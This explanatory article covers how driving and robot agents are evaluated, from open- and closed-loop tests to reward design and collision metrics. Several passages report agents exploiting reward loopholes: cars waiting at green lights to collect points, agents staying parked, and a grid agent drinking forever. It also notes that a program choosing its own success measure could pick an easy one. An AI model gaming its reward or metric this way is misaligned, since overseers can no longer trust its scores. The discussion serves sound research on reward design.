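# Performance Metrics for Autonomous Driving and Robotic Agents, and What They Miss

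## What is measured when a driving or robot agent is tested

Performance metrics are the numbers that engineers, researchers and regulators use to judge how well a self-driving vehicle or a robot does its task. Some would make sense to anyone, such as kilometres driven, red lights run, or seconds needed to fold a shirt. Others come from machine learning and describe the trained model, such as how closely its predicted movements match a person's. A useless robot can still score well on the second kind, so readers of a published score need to know what it measures and the test conditions.

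### Policies, episodes and rewards

An agent is a vehicle or robot together with its policy, the rule that picks its next action from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a trained neural network that takes in camera images and speed or joint readings and outputs steering or joint commands. An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting state until it succeeds, it fails or someone stops it.

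Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the agent copies recorded demonstrations from a teacher, often a person who drives the car or guides the robot arm by remote control. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total difference between its actions and the teacher's across all the recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. A reward function scores each step, the scores over an episode add up to the return, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Most of it therefore happens in simulators.

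*CaRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated car to follow a route. The reward is essentially route completion, the percentage of the route that the car covers. A driving fault either ends the episode, so the car earns no further reward, or multiplies the reward by a factor below one. If a fault ends the episode 40 percent of the way along the route, the car earns at most about 40 percent of the reward for a clean run.

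In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had a two-armed robot make espresso. The robot has to grind the beans, tamp the coffee, lock the holder into a commercial machine, extract a double shot and serve it. It receives a reward of −1 for every time step before the last. The reward for the last step is 0 if the robot has succeeded and a large negative number if it has failed. A successful run of 5,000 steps therefore has a return of about −5,000, and one of 4,000 steps about −4,000. Working faster improves the return, and avoiding failure improves it much more. The robot learned first from human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

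Amin and colleagues reported the success rate, as judged by human raters, and the number of successes per hour, rather than the return. Success at making espresso meant finishing every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as spilling the coffee. A reader can understand this measure without knowing how large the penalty for failure was.

### Behaviour, domain and model metrics

In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) found 50 metrics in the imitation-learning literature and sorted them into three kinds.

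Behaviour metrics compare the agent with its teacher, by the reward each collects or by the distance between their movements. A common one puts the agent on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0 and the teacher scores 1:

performance = (agent's reward − random agent's reward) / (teacher's reward − random agent's reward)

A score measured against a teacher depends on how good the teacher is. Suppose the best possible reward is 100, the teacher collects 75 and a random agent collects 0. An agent that also collects 75 gets a perfect score of 1, although it is 25 points short of what the task allows. Distance can also be misleading, because an agent that follows the teacher's path exactly but stops just before the goal can score better than one that reaches the goal by another path.

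Domain metrics are meaningful in only one field. The survey's example for driving is traffic infractions, which don't apply to a robot that stacks blocks.

Model metrics measure how well the network has learned. The most common is accuracy, the share of the teacher's actions that the network predicts correctly. Gavenski and colleagues consider these metrics useful during training but poor evidence of how well the agent performs the task.

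The survey's categories overlap. It lists success rate under behaviour and failure rate under robotics domain metrics, although for the same goal the two add up to 100 percent. Still, the classification usefully separates three questions that a single score tends to blur, namely whether the agent acts like its teacher, whether it does the job properly by the standards of the field, and whether the network has learned its training material.

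### The main domain metrics

The survey names four measures for driving and two for robots.

| Measure | What it records | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | Metres or kilometres covered in an episode, or between two incidents | How far does the agent get? |
| Infractions | Driving faults such as collisions or red lights run, per episode or per kilometre | Does it keep to the rules of the road? |
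| Time-to-collision (TTC) | Seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion | How near is a crash at this moment? |
| Headway | Gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres or in seconds at present speed | How much room is there if that vehicle brakes? |
| Completion time | Time from the start until the agent reaches the goal | How fast does it work? |
| Failure rate | Share of episodes in which the agent does not reach the stated goal | How often does it fail? |

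Time to collision (TTC) and headway are easy to confuse. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres behind another travelling at 5, the gap closes by 5 metres each second, so the TTC is 4 seconds. The headway is 20 metres, or 2 seconds at the rear car's speed. If the car in front were also travelling at 10 metres per second, the headway would still be 2 seconds, but there would be no TTC because the gap would not be closing.

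The distance an agent drives between failures needs to be reported with the test conditions. Agents trained in Gigaflow, a simulator where they learn by driving among copies of themselves, reportedly drove more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. That traffic was simulated as objects and lanes, without camera images, so the figure does not convert into kilometres on a real street.

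Gavenski and colleagues favour keeping such measures separate from the reward, so that a researcher can see each aspect of the driving on its own. They also complain that the robotics papers they read gave failure rates without explaining the failures.

### How a low prediction error can go with a failed task

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a low-cost robot arm picking up a green ball lying among two red ones and dropping it in a basket. Cowling measured how far each policy's predicted actions were from the demonstrator's on 25 demonstrations held out from training, then compared these errors with the results of 930 runs that the same policies had already made on the real arm in an earlier study.

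The policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96 percent of its runs the arm never left its resting position.

Both things can be true because of how the recordings begin. Each demonstration starts with a short idle stretch before the person moves, and on those frames the correct prediction is to hold still, so a policy that would never start moving gets them right. The later frames don't expose the failure, because in all of them the demonstrator has already started moving the arm. When Cowling cut the idle stretch from the training data and retrained, success for matched versions of this policy went from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70.

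The ranking across all the policies deserves some caution, since Cowling scored some over 24 predicted steps and others over as many as 100, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both were scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38 and 73 percent. Nearly all of the difference in success came from runs in which the arm failed to start. The tests covered one task on one arm in one laboratory. The light was dimmer than in the recordings, which probably explains some of the failures to start.

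Averaging error over a whole recording also hides failures. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper moving a bottle. Carrying the bottle takes up most of the recording and can follow many paths, so a policy that lifts the bottle higher than the human demonstrator did has a large error but still succeeds. The grasp is brief and has to be exact, so a small miss there ruins the run while adding almost nothing to the average.

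Prediction error still gives some information about success. Across 27 trained policies in simulation, Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.61 between ordinary prediction error and success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. But among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was +0.90, so lower error tended to go with lower success in a kind of comparison that developers often want to make.

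### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

The prediction errors in these two studies come from open-loop evaluation, in which the agent sees recorded data and proposes a movement, and the evaluator compares it with the recording. The proposal does not affect what the agent sees next, because the recording is fixed. In closed-loop evaluation, the agent acts, and each action changes what it meets next. Cowling's runs on the real arm were closed-loop.

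The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests matters most for small errors that add up. If a driving policy steers slightly too far to the right, the recording in an open-loop test puts it back in the human driver's position at every frame, so each error looks harmless. In a closed-loop test, each error starts from where the previous one left the car, and the car drifts onto the kerb after some seconds.

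Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give four reasons why the two procedures disagree:

- An open-loop test scores the policy in situations that the human driver got into, a closed-loop test in situations that the policy itself got into.
- Open-loop measures often penalise a movement that differs from the recording but is just as good, such as waiting at a junction where the human went ahead.
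- In an open-loop test the other road users do not respond to the agent, and the score usually takes no account of broken traffic rules.
- Closed-loop results also depend on the software that turns a plan into steering and braking, on the simulator's physics and on chance, none of which need show up in a recording.

Some properties of a driver cannot vary in an open-loop test. One example, from *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, is progress along the route. The recording fixes how far the car gets, so a planner that stays safe by driving very slowly looks no slower than any other. Open-loop driving tests usually measure displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones. Earlier work cited in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no reliable correlation between this error and closed-loop driving scores.

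Developers still use open-loop tests because they take few resources to run, are repeatable and can use camera images from real streets. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) seems roughly right to treat their scores as auxiliary, since the tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

Some tests are mixed, so a label such as "closed-loop" may not be enough to tell what a test can show. *DriveE2E* (2025) separates where the agent's view comes from and what controls the other traffic, both of which are worth checking. Its simulator generates the view from wherever the agent has driven, as in any closed-loop test, but the other vehicles replay recorded paths, so if the agent brakes, the car behind it will not brake in response.

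### Simulator, test track and public road

A closed-loop test of a driving agent can take place in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road. In a simulator, the evaluator can run the same situation a thousand times without risk of injury, but the physics, the images and the behaviour of other drivers are all modelled. On a test track, the vehicle, brakes and sensors are real, but staff stage the traffic. They can repeat a dangerous manoeuvre, but only one they thought to stage. On a public road, the traffic is real too, but situations almost never repeat exactly, and serious events are so rare that it takes a great deal of driving to learn how often they happen.

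*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examines about 100 papers that used CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, and a main theme is how much the simulator leaves out. One agent, Roach, drives well in CARLA but transfers poorly, because the images, the vehicle's handling and the behaviour of other traffic all differ outside it. Even within simulation, policies trained in one town or one kind of weather often fail in another. Some tests also ignore the small errors that real steering and brakes introduce, and so overstate the safety margin. Many of the papers include no real-world test.

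### Ninety-five metrics in one simulator

All these papers used the same simulator, so one might expect their results to line up. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 different metrics in them, which they put into four groups:

- task completion and progress, such as success rate, route completion and distance driven;
- safety and comfort, such as collision rate, infractions and deviation from the lane centre;
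- efficiency, such as completion time and average speed;
- overall performance, such as reward and driving score (route completion multiplied by a penalty for infractions).

Only eleven of the 95 metrics appear in at least five studies, so a reader comparing two papers may find none that both report.

Papers can report a metric under the same name and still measure different things. Reward is the most common entry on the list, with 54 papers cited for it, but it is also the least comparable because each team writes its own reward function. A return of 800 under one function and 300 under another doesn't show which car drives better. Success rate, with 44 papers, is also hard to compare because experiments define success differently. One experiment allows 8 seconds to cross an intersection, while another allows 300 seconds to finish a route. Some end the episode as a failure when the car crosses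 a lane marking, and others let it drive on. The test environments differ as much. Most of the work uses CARLA's two simplest towns, some of it on empty roads, while one study fills a T-junction with up to 450 vehicles and pedestrians.

Combining results from separate papers is perhaps a bigger problem than the number of metrics. Gavenski and colleagues note that a new metric does little harm if the researchers who introduce it rerun every competing method and score them all with it. Problems arise when figures from separate papers are copied into one table, and this is hard to avoid when test environments differ, since 42 of the 66 environments in their survey appeared only once. Shared benchmarks such as the CARLA Leaderboard, with set routes and a set scoring rule, remove much of the difficulty, but Delavari and colleagues cite just 11 papers that reported a driving score. Guan and colleagues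 would compare results only within the same evaluation protocol. For two CARLA papers without a common benchmark, that means checking the town, the traffic, the time limit and the definition of failure before comparing the percentages.

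## Deciding what goes into the reward and what is measured separately

Designers can include collisions, time-to-collision and headway in a reward function as well as use them to evaluate a trained agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists all three among the quantities that designers reward or penalise, usually in a weighted sum. For each one, designers must choose whether to train the agent on it or only measure it afterwards.

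The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) is fairly typical. At each time step the car earns points for progress along the lane and for its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and loses points for distance from the lane centre. At the end it gets a bonus for completing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

### Reasons to keep measures out of the reward

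Some agents learn without a reward. Gavenski and colleagues treat the reward as inaccessible to an imitation learner, even where the simulator supplies one, and regard training on it as contrary to the method. Developers often turn to imitation because they can't easily write the behaviour they want as a reward, but they still need some other measure to score the result.

The total reward doesn't show which behaviour changed. Suppose a reward pays 1 point per 100 metres and deducts 10 for a collision. A car that drives 2 km without a collision earns 20 points, and so does a car that drives 3 km and collides once. Reporting distance and collisions separately shows the difference between the two cars.

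Separate measures also let a designer study one behaviour without rewriting the reward. To find out whether a car changes lanes too often, the designer can count lane changes in existing runs. Adding a lane-change penalty to the reward means training a new policy, whose returns are not comparable with the old policy's.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes simulated drivers whose reward weights are random and change from one episode to the next. The penalty for a collision is a tenth of the car's speed plus a random number between 0 and 3. A driver also loses points when its time-to-collision falls below a random threshold between 0 and 10 seconds. Two drivers who behave identically in the same traffic can therefore earn different returns, so comparing them requires a measure that is the same for both.

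### Hints that are not goals

The remaining reason for separation is that a training signal often rewards behaviour that nobody wants for its own sake. If a car earns a reward only on arrival, an untrained car may never arrive and so never learn anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good driving, which researchers call reward shaping. The agent receives the sum of these shaping rewards and a true reward, which measures the outcomes people want.

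A reward for keeping to the lane centre is a common hint. Staying in the centre isn't the purpose of a trip, and a good driver sometimes moves away from it to give a cyclist room. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) make the same point about a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and were confident that 13 used such hints, known as shaping, while two more arguably did. Of the ten papers they examined closely, eight were among the 13, and none of those eight stated which part of its reward was the goal and which part was a hint.

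The 2026 reward described above still has a lane-centre penalty. Its speed bonus mostly rewards distance a second time over a whole route, because speed added up over equal time steps is proportional to distance. A fast drive and a slow drive over the same route therefore receive the same total bonus, unless the training discounts later rewards, as it usually does.

Hints can do damage because they accumulate. Roach, the CARLA agent mentioned earlier, learned from a reward that gave the car points at every time step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. *CaRL* reports that cars trained on this reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, so a car that sat through the green soon collected easy points again at the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but after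 training they still approached green lights more slowly than usual. Delavari and colleagues list another reward with the same weakness, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car can collect indefinitely.

There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

shaping reward for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

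Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the destination in kilometres, driving 1 km closer earns 1 point, driving 1 km farther away loses 1 point, and driving in a full circle earns nothing overall. Over a whole episode, the intermediate values cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, every drive from the same starting point gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which drive ranks higher. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for episodes without an end, where such shaping preserves the ranking of all possible behaviours if and only if those behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. A lane-centre penalty applied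 at every step does not cancel like this.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues reviewed every paper on the subject that they found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. For most of the ten papers they studied closely, they had to write to the researchers to learn what the reward was. Only one paper fully reported its reward, discount factor, end conditions and time step. They developed eight checks from this work.

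| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, with no argument that this is harmless |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even at a crash rate people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that raises their return, such as circling to collect progress points |
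| Missing attributes | The reward omits something that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent trained well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or of the task |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault. Knox and colleagues treat failures of the other four as reasons to look more closely. The checks on preference order and risk tolerance are the most useful for judging published work, because they require only the reward function and arithmetic.

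### A crash halfway against a parked car

To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked.

The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. For example, the reward in the original CARLA paper gives about 1 point per metre of progress, so on a 1 km route Knox and colleagues estimate about 1,003 points for a completed trip, 501 for the crash and 0 for the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Without it, the count is six of eight.

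These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers and left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Still, most of the gaps are so wide that different assumptions about the route would hardly matter.

Under a reward that fails this test, a car earns more by setting off than by staying parked, however likely a crash is. A car that crashes on 99 trips out of 100 would still have a higher average return than one that never moves. The reward doesn't teach the car to crash, since completing a trip earns more than either crashing or staying parked.

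The reward in *CaRL* produces the same ordering. A full route is worth 100 points and a collision subtracts 1, so by the published formula a crash halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns 0. The penalty is deliberately small because an untrained car crashes constantly, and if each crash subtracted more points than the driving before it had earned, the car would learn to stay put. CARLA's driving score also ranks the crash above the parked car, because the parked car has completed none of its route. The check is therefore worth running on published metrics as well as on rewards.

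### How much crash risk a reward accepts

The two rewards that passed still had to face the check on risk tolerance. It asks how likely success must be before driving is worth as much as staying parked. If p is that probability, and G stands for the return of each drive, then

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a completed trip earns +1, staying parked earns 0, a crash costs 10, and each trip is 10 km long. Then

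0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10), so p = 10/11

That is ten completed trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues turn this into a distance by assuming that the crash happens halfway through a trip:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (10 + 0.5) × 10 = 105 km

Under this reward, driving has the same expected return as leaving the car parked if the car crashes once every 105 km, and a higher one if it crashes less often. This figure does not predict how often a car trained on the reward will crash, because that also depends on how well the training goes.

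Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with police-reported crash rates for US drivers and with a rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, which they made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. All nine allow more frequent crashes than this drunk teenager would have. The strictest allows a crash about every 1.02 km, while the teenager would crash roughly once every 2,000 km. To match the teenager's rate, the reward in the worked example would need a crash penalty of about 200 instead of 10.

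The threshold distance per crash depends heavily on the length of the trip. With the same returns and a trip of 1 km, it falls from 105 km to 10.5 km. One of the real rewards gave +1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty for each time step. Knox and colleagues estimated the crossing at about 20 metres, which puts the threshold at 0.11 km per crash. Comparing this with human drivers is somewhat unfair, since their average includes long stretches of empty road and this task consists only of the dangerous part. But p was 0.83, so a crash on about one crossing in six would be acceptable under this reward, which is far too many by any standard.

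One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that the car may learn never to drive, which is why *CaRL* uses a small one. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or beginning with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. In their view, the true reward describes the task, so it should not depend on how good the driver currently is. A lenient reward seems defensible for training, provided that someone counts the crashes separately and doesn't present the return as evidence of safety.

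Setting the true value is harder. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) favours putting the objectives in a fixed order of priority, because in a weighted sum enough progress can always outweigh a collision. However, a car that never moves has a perfect safety record, so a strict order also needs a minimum level of progress. The 2025 survey of motion planning advises designers to define a successful trip first, then add only the terms they need, because extra terms conflict with one another and obscure the goal.

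### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

The preference check gives a yes or a no for one pair of drives. Muslimani and colleagues extend it to a score. A person ranks a set of drives, the reward function ranks the same drives by return, and the score measures how far the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The score runs from −1, when the reward completely reverses a person's ranking of outcomes, to 1, when it fully agrees. Suppose a person ranks a successful drive above a parked car and a parked car above a crash. A reward that swaps the crash and the parked car agrees on two pairs and disagrees on one, so it scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Seven of the nine rewards in Knox and colleagues' review would get this score.

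The score reflects only the drives included in the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which success returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. This reward ranks the three drives correctly and scores 1. But a car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an average return of 4, so the reward prefers it to parking. Someone who would keep that car off the road disagrees with the reward, but the score shows this only if the ranking includes that mix of successes and crashes, in which case it drops to 2/3.

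This method needs neither a known true reward nor a training run. Muslimani and colleagues tried it with 11 practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a simulated task. Having the score raised their rate of picking rewards that trained good agents by 41 percent. That is encouraging, but the group was small and the task, a grid of squares with food and water in the corners, was much simpler than driving.

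### The case for making reward and metric agree

Measuring performance completely separately from the reward makes failures harder to diagnose. Suppose a trained car collides often. The reward may have penalized collisions too lightly, or it may have penalized them heavily and training failed to find a policy that avoids them. These problems need quite different remedies, and a count of collisions can't distinguish between them. Google DeepMind (2020) describes reward design and algorithm design as separate parts of building an agent. If an agent exploits a loophole in its reward, the task is badly specified, but the learning algorithm may be working perfectly.

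For this reason, Knox and colleagues argue that the return from the true reward should, if possible, be the main metric used for evaluation. Most of the eight papers with reward shaping that they studied closely compared agents on other measures, and only three reported the return at all. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the bad driving the reward caused.

Their remedy is to define the true reward separately from the hints and report both returns. If the shaped return is high and the true return is low, the agent has learned to follow the hints rather than achieve the goal. If both are low, the problem is more likely to be the training. Judging whether a return is high or low requires a reference point, such as the returns that a competent rule-based driver earns under the same two reward definitions.

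*CaRL* tests how closely a reward can agree with the driving score. A car that finishes the route without an infraction gets the highest possible return and driving score. The researchers compared this reward with Roach's shaped reward at two mini-batch sizes (the number of recorded steps used for each network update). The figures are driving scores averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
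|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 | 2 |
| *CaRL* (close to the metric) | 21 | 38 |

At the usual mini-batch size of 256, the shaped reward clearly outperformed the simpler one, which helps explain why designers keep using shaped rewards. At 1,024, cars trained on the shaped reward got stuck, and on many routes they did not drive at all, because standing still earned reward for good position and heading. With 300 million training steps and even larger mini-batches, cars trained on a version of the simpler reward scored 64. The case for shaped rewards therefore looks weaker when a team can run a lot of simulation.

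Two measures can agree on the best possible drive and still rank other drives differently. For example, a car that clips another vehicle a tenth of the way along the route and then finishes would keep a good part of its driving score. Under *CaRL*'s reward, the episode would end at the collision with about 9 points out of 100.

When the reward matches the metric, any fault in the metric also carries over into training. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Both average 50 percent of the route, though most passengers would much prefer the second service. A team that used average progress for both training and evaluation would see no difference between them. This is one form of Goodhart's law, that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. It is probably best to match the true reward to one main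 metric and keep several other measures that aren't used in training.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers usually revise a reward after first writing it. Eight of the research teams in Knox and colleagues' review described how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92 percent of the 24 experts they surveyed also used trial and error, and then studied its effects.

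Booth and colleagues used the same kind of food-and-water grid that Muslimani and colleagues later used. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The metric is the number of time steps without hunger. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the rewards by this metric, then retrained and ranked them again with one training setting changed. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would be an identical order, so how well a reward worked with one discount factor or learning rate barely predicted how well it would work with another.

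Reward tuning can bias published comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes its reward while working with its own algorithm and then trains a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival starts at a disadvantage. If the team also uses the return as the score, it introduces the bias a second time. Choosing the metric before tuning begins removes at least this second bias.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the grid. Of these, 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to describe the task in at least some layouts, and 97 percent added hints, although the available algorithms could learn without them. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Roach's red-light reward has much the same flaw. Most participants chose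 rewards by rating how good each situation was, and fewer than a third mentioned how the points would add up over time.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted it, meaning that one of their earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This result deserves more caution. The threshold for "clearly" works out to 4 extra hunger-free steps in an episode of 200, and with about four rewards per person and three algorithms, some such cases would probably turn up by chance. The study also covered only one small task.

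Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate in two cases. A designer may tune hints that are openly labelled as hints, because those are part of the training method. A designer may also change the true reward after watching an agent and realising that the task description was wrong.

Language models now do some of this tuning. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI models write the code for a driving reward, and a separate "fitness function", the success rate, measures the resulting policy. This separation is essential because a program that chose both the reward and the measure of success could do well by choosing an easy measure. However, anything the success rate leaves out, such as a hard but harmless brake, has no influence on which reward is selected.

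### Recording what stays outside the reward

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers write for a system and update for as long as it is in use. One entry lists the performance metrics in the reward and any that the designers used for tuning but left out of the reward. Another lists "oversight metrics", which are outside the reward but matter to the people responsible for the system. For each oversight metric, the developers explain why it is not in the reward and why someone has to watch it. A further entry records known cases of agents exploiting the reward.

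Listing the metrics used for tuning is useful. If a team has adjusted its reward twenty times to reduce collisions, its collision count is no longer an independent check, even if the reward never included collisions.

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the idea with a controller that recommends speed changes to automated cars near a freeway exit. Its reward covers collisions, steady speed and following distance. In the example, residents complain about traffic, and the operators discover that the controller has been slowing diesel vehicles and adding to their congestion. None of the reward's terms distinguishes diesel vehicles from others, so the return could be good despite the problem. The operators add the flow of diesel vehicles as an oversight metric and leave the reward alone while a task force decides whether to retrain the controller or restrict diesel traffic on nearby residential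 streets. The second option would not involve the reward.

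## Counting distance and infractions, and combining them into a driving score

A collision count means little without a divisor, such as the number of episodes or the kilometres driven, and the choice of divisor can determine which of two agents looks safer. A combined score such as CARLA's driving score also requires choosing how much weight to give each infraction.

### Distance travelled and route completion

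Distance travelled is usually averaged per episode. It depends on the route and the rules for ending an episode as well as on the driving, so a car that covers 3 km of a 10 km route scores higher than one that finishes a 1 km route. Route completion, the percentage of the route covered, corrects for this.

Averaging these percentages gives every route the same weight, whatever its length. Suppose a test has a 1 km route and a 9 km route. Car A finishes the short route and covers 3 km of the long one, for an average route completion of 67 percent. Car B gets stuck at the start of the short route and finishes the long one, for an average of 50 percent. Car A scores higher, although it drove 4 km in total and car B drove 9 km.

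Some papers use "route completion" to mean something else. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the number of routes a car finishes in one episode, which is why the paper's own agent can score 3.97.

### Collisions per episode, per kilometre and per time step

Huang, Sheng and colleagues trained their agent and 11 others in CARLA and reported collisions in three ways. An episode ended at the first collision, after 3 km, or when the car got stuck or strayed from its lane. These are four of the agents at the end of training:

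| Agent | Distance per episode | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km | Collisions per 1,000 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | 14 m | 8.3% | 130.77 | 3.03 |
| VLM-SR | 53 m | 2.4% | 42.73 | 0.19 |
| Revolve-auto | 1,284 m | 93.0% | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 1,347 m | 19.0% | 1.61 | 0.36 |

VLM-SR has the lowest collision rate of all 12 agents per episode and per time step, mainly because it drove at only 1.5 km/h. Revolve-auto has the lowest rate per kilometre, although it crashed in 93 percent of its episodes. TIRL-SAC's only reward was a penalty for collisions, and the car learned to hardly move. Its collision rate is a small fraction of Revolve-auto's per episode but about 160 times higher per kilometre.

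Dividing by distance is usually the better choice, but a rate per kilometre makes a car look safer if it drives on long, empty roads, so rates are only comparable on the same routes. The rate also depends on how it is averaged. DriveVLM-RL's 0.19 collisions per episode over 1.347 km would be 0.14 per kilometre, far below the 1.61 in the table. The columns may cover different stretches of training, or the 1.61 may be an average of separate rates for each episode, in which a crash after 5 metres counts as 200 collisions per kilometre. DriveVLM-RL does much better than Revolve-auto when the averages are divided (0.14 against 0.72), but worse on the reported rates. Reporting total collisions and total kilometres avoids this problem.

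### Infractions by type

CARLA's leaderboard reports each type of infraction as events per kilometre. This works fairly well for collisions but less well for infractions that can occur only in certain situations, such as running a red light. Suppose car A drives 10 km, meets 4 red lights and runs 2 of them, while car B drives 10 km, meets 60 and runs 3. Car A has the lower rate per kilometre, 0.2 against 0.3, but it ran half of the red lights it met, while car B ran one in twenty.

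Counting each infraction type separately can also count one mistake twice. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) recorded the infractions of TransFuser++, an imitation-learning agent, on CARLA's long routes. Most were collisions, and many of the timeouts and blocked cars resulted from an earlier collision.

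The raw counts help check claims about the combined score. Koran and colleagues gave TransFuser++ a module that estimates collision risk and reported a 14.12 percent relative gain in driving score. According to the paper's absolute figures, collected in Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, the score rose from 4.44 to 5.07 out of 100, while collisions fell from 1.65 to 1.61 per kilometre, or by about 2 percent.

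### How hard the car hits

A collision rate counts a scrape and a high-speed crash the same. Collision speed, the speed at the moment of impact, distinguishes them, but its average depends on what it is divided by. During training, Huang, Sheng and colleagues averaged it over every time step, counting steps without a collision as zero. In testing, they averaged it over collisions only. DriveVLM-RL's figure was 0.004 km/h by the first method and 1.75 km/h by the second. Only the second describes how hard the car hits when it collides.

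One agent can crash more often than another but less severely. In an experiment without a collision penalty, the agent DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 collisions per test episode at an average of 0.69 km/h, while VLM-RL had 0.13 at an average of 4.59 km/h. Such averages can depend on very few crashes. The 1.75 km/h above is a mean over three training runs with a standard deviation of 3.02, which is possible only if two of the three speeds were almost zero and the third was about 5.2.

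Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use the change in velocity at impact, which predicts injuries better than a plain count does. For a vehicle i that collides with j, it is

Δv of i = mass of j / (mass of i + mass of j) × (1 + e) × closing speed

Here e is 0.1, which allows for a slight bounce, and the closing speed is measured along the line between the two centres. If two cars of equal mass close at 10 metres per second, each has a Δv of 0.5 × 1.1 × 10 = 5.5 metres per second.

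Cornelisse and colleagues compute Δv for the agent's own vehicle, which makes it a poor measure of harm to pedestrians. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the car's Δv is about 0.5 metres per second, while the pedestrian's is about 10.5.

The average Δv per collision can also improve when the driving gets worse. An agent that has one crash with a Δv of 10 metres per second has an average of 10. If it also taps nine bumpers at 0.5 each, the average drops to 1.45. The share of severe crashes has the same weakness, so it needs to be read together with the collision rate.

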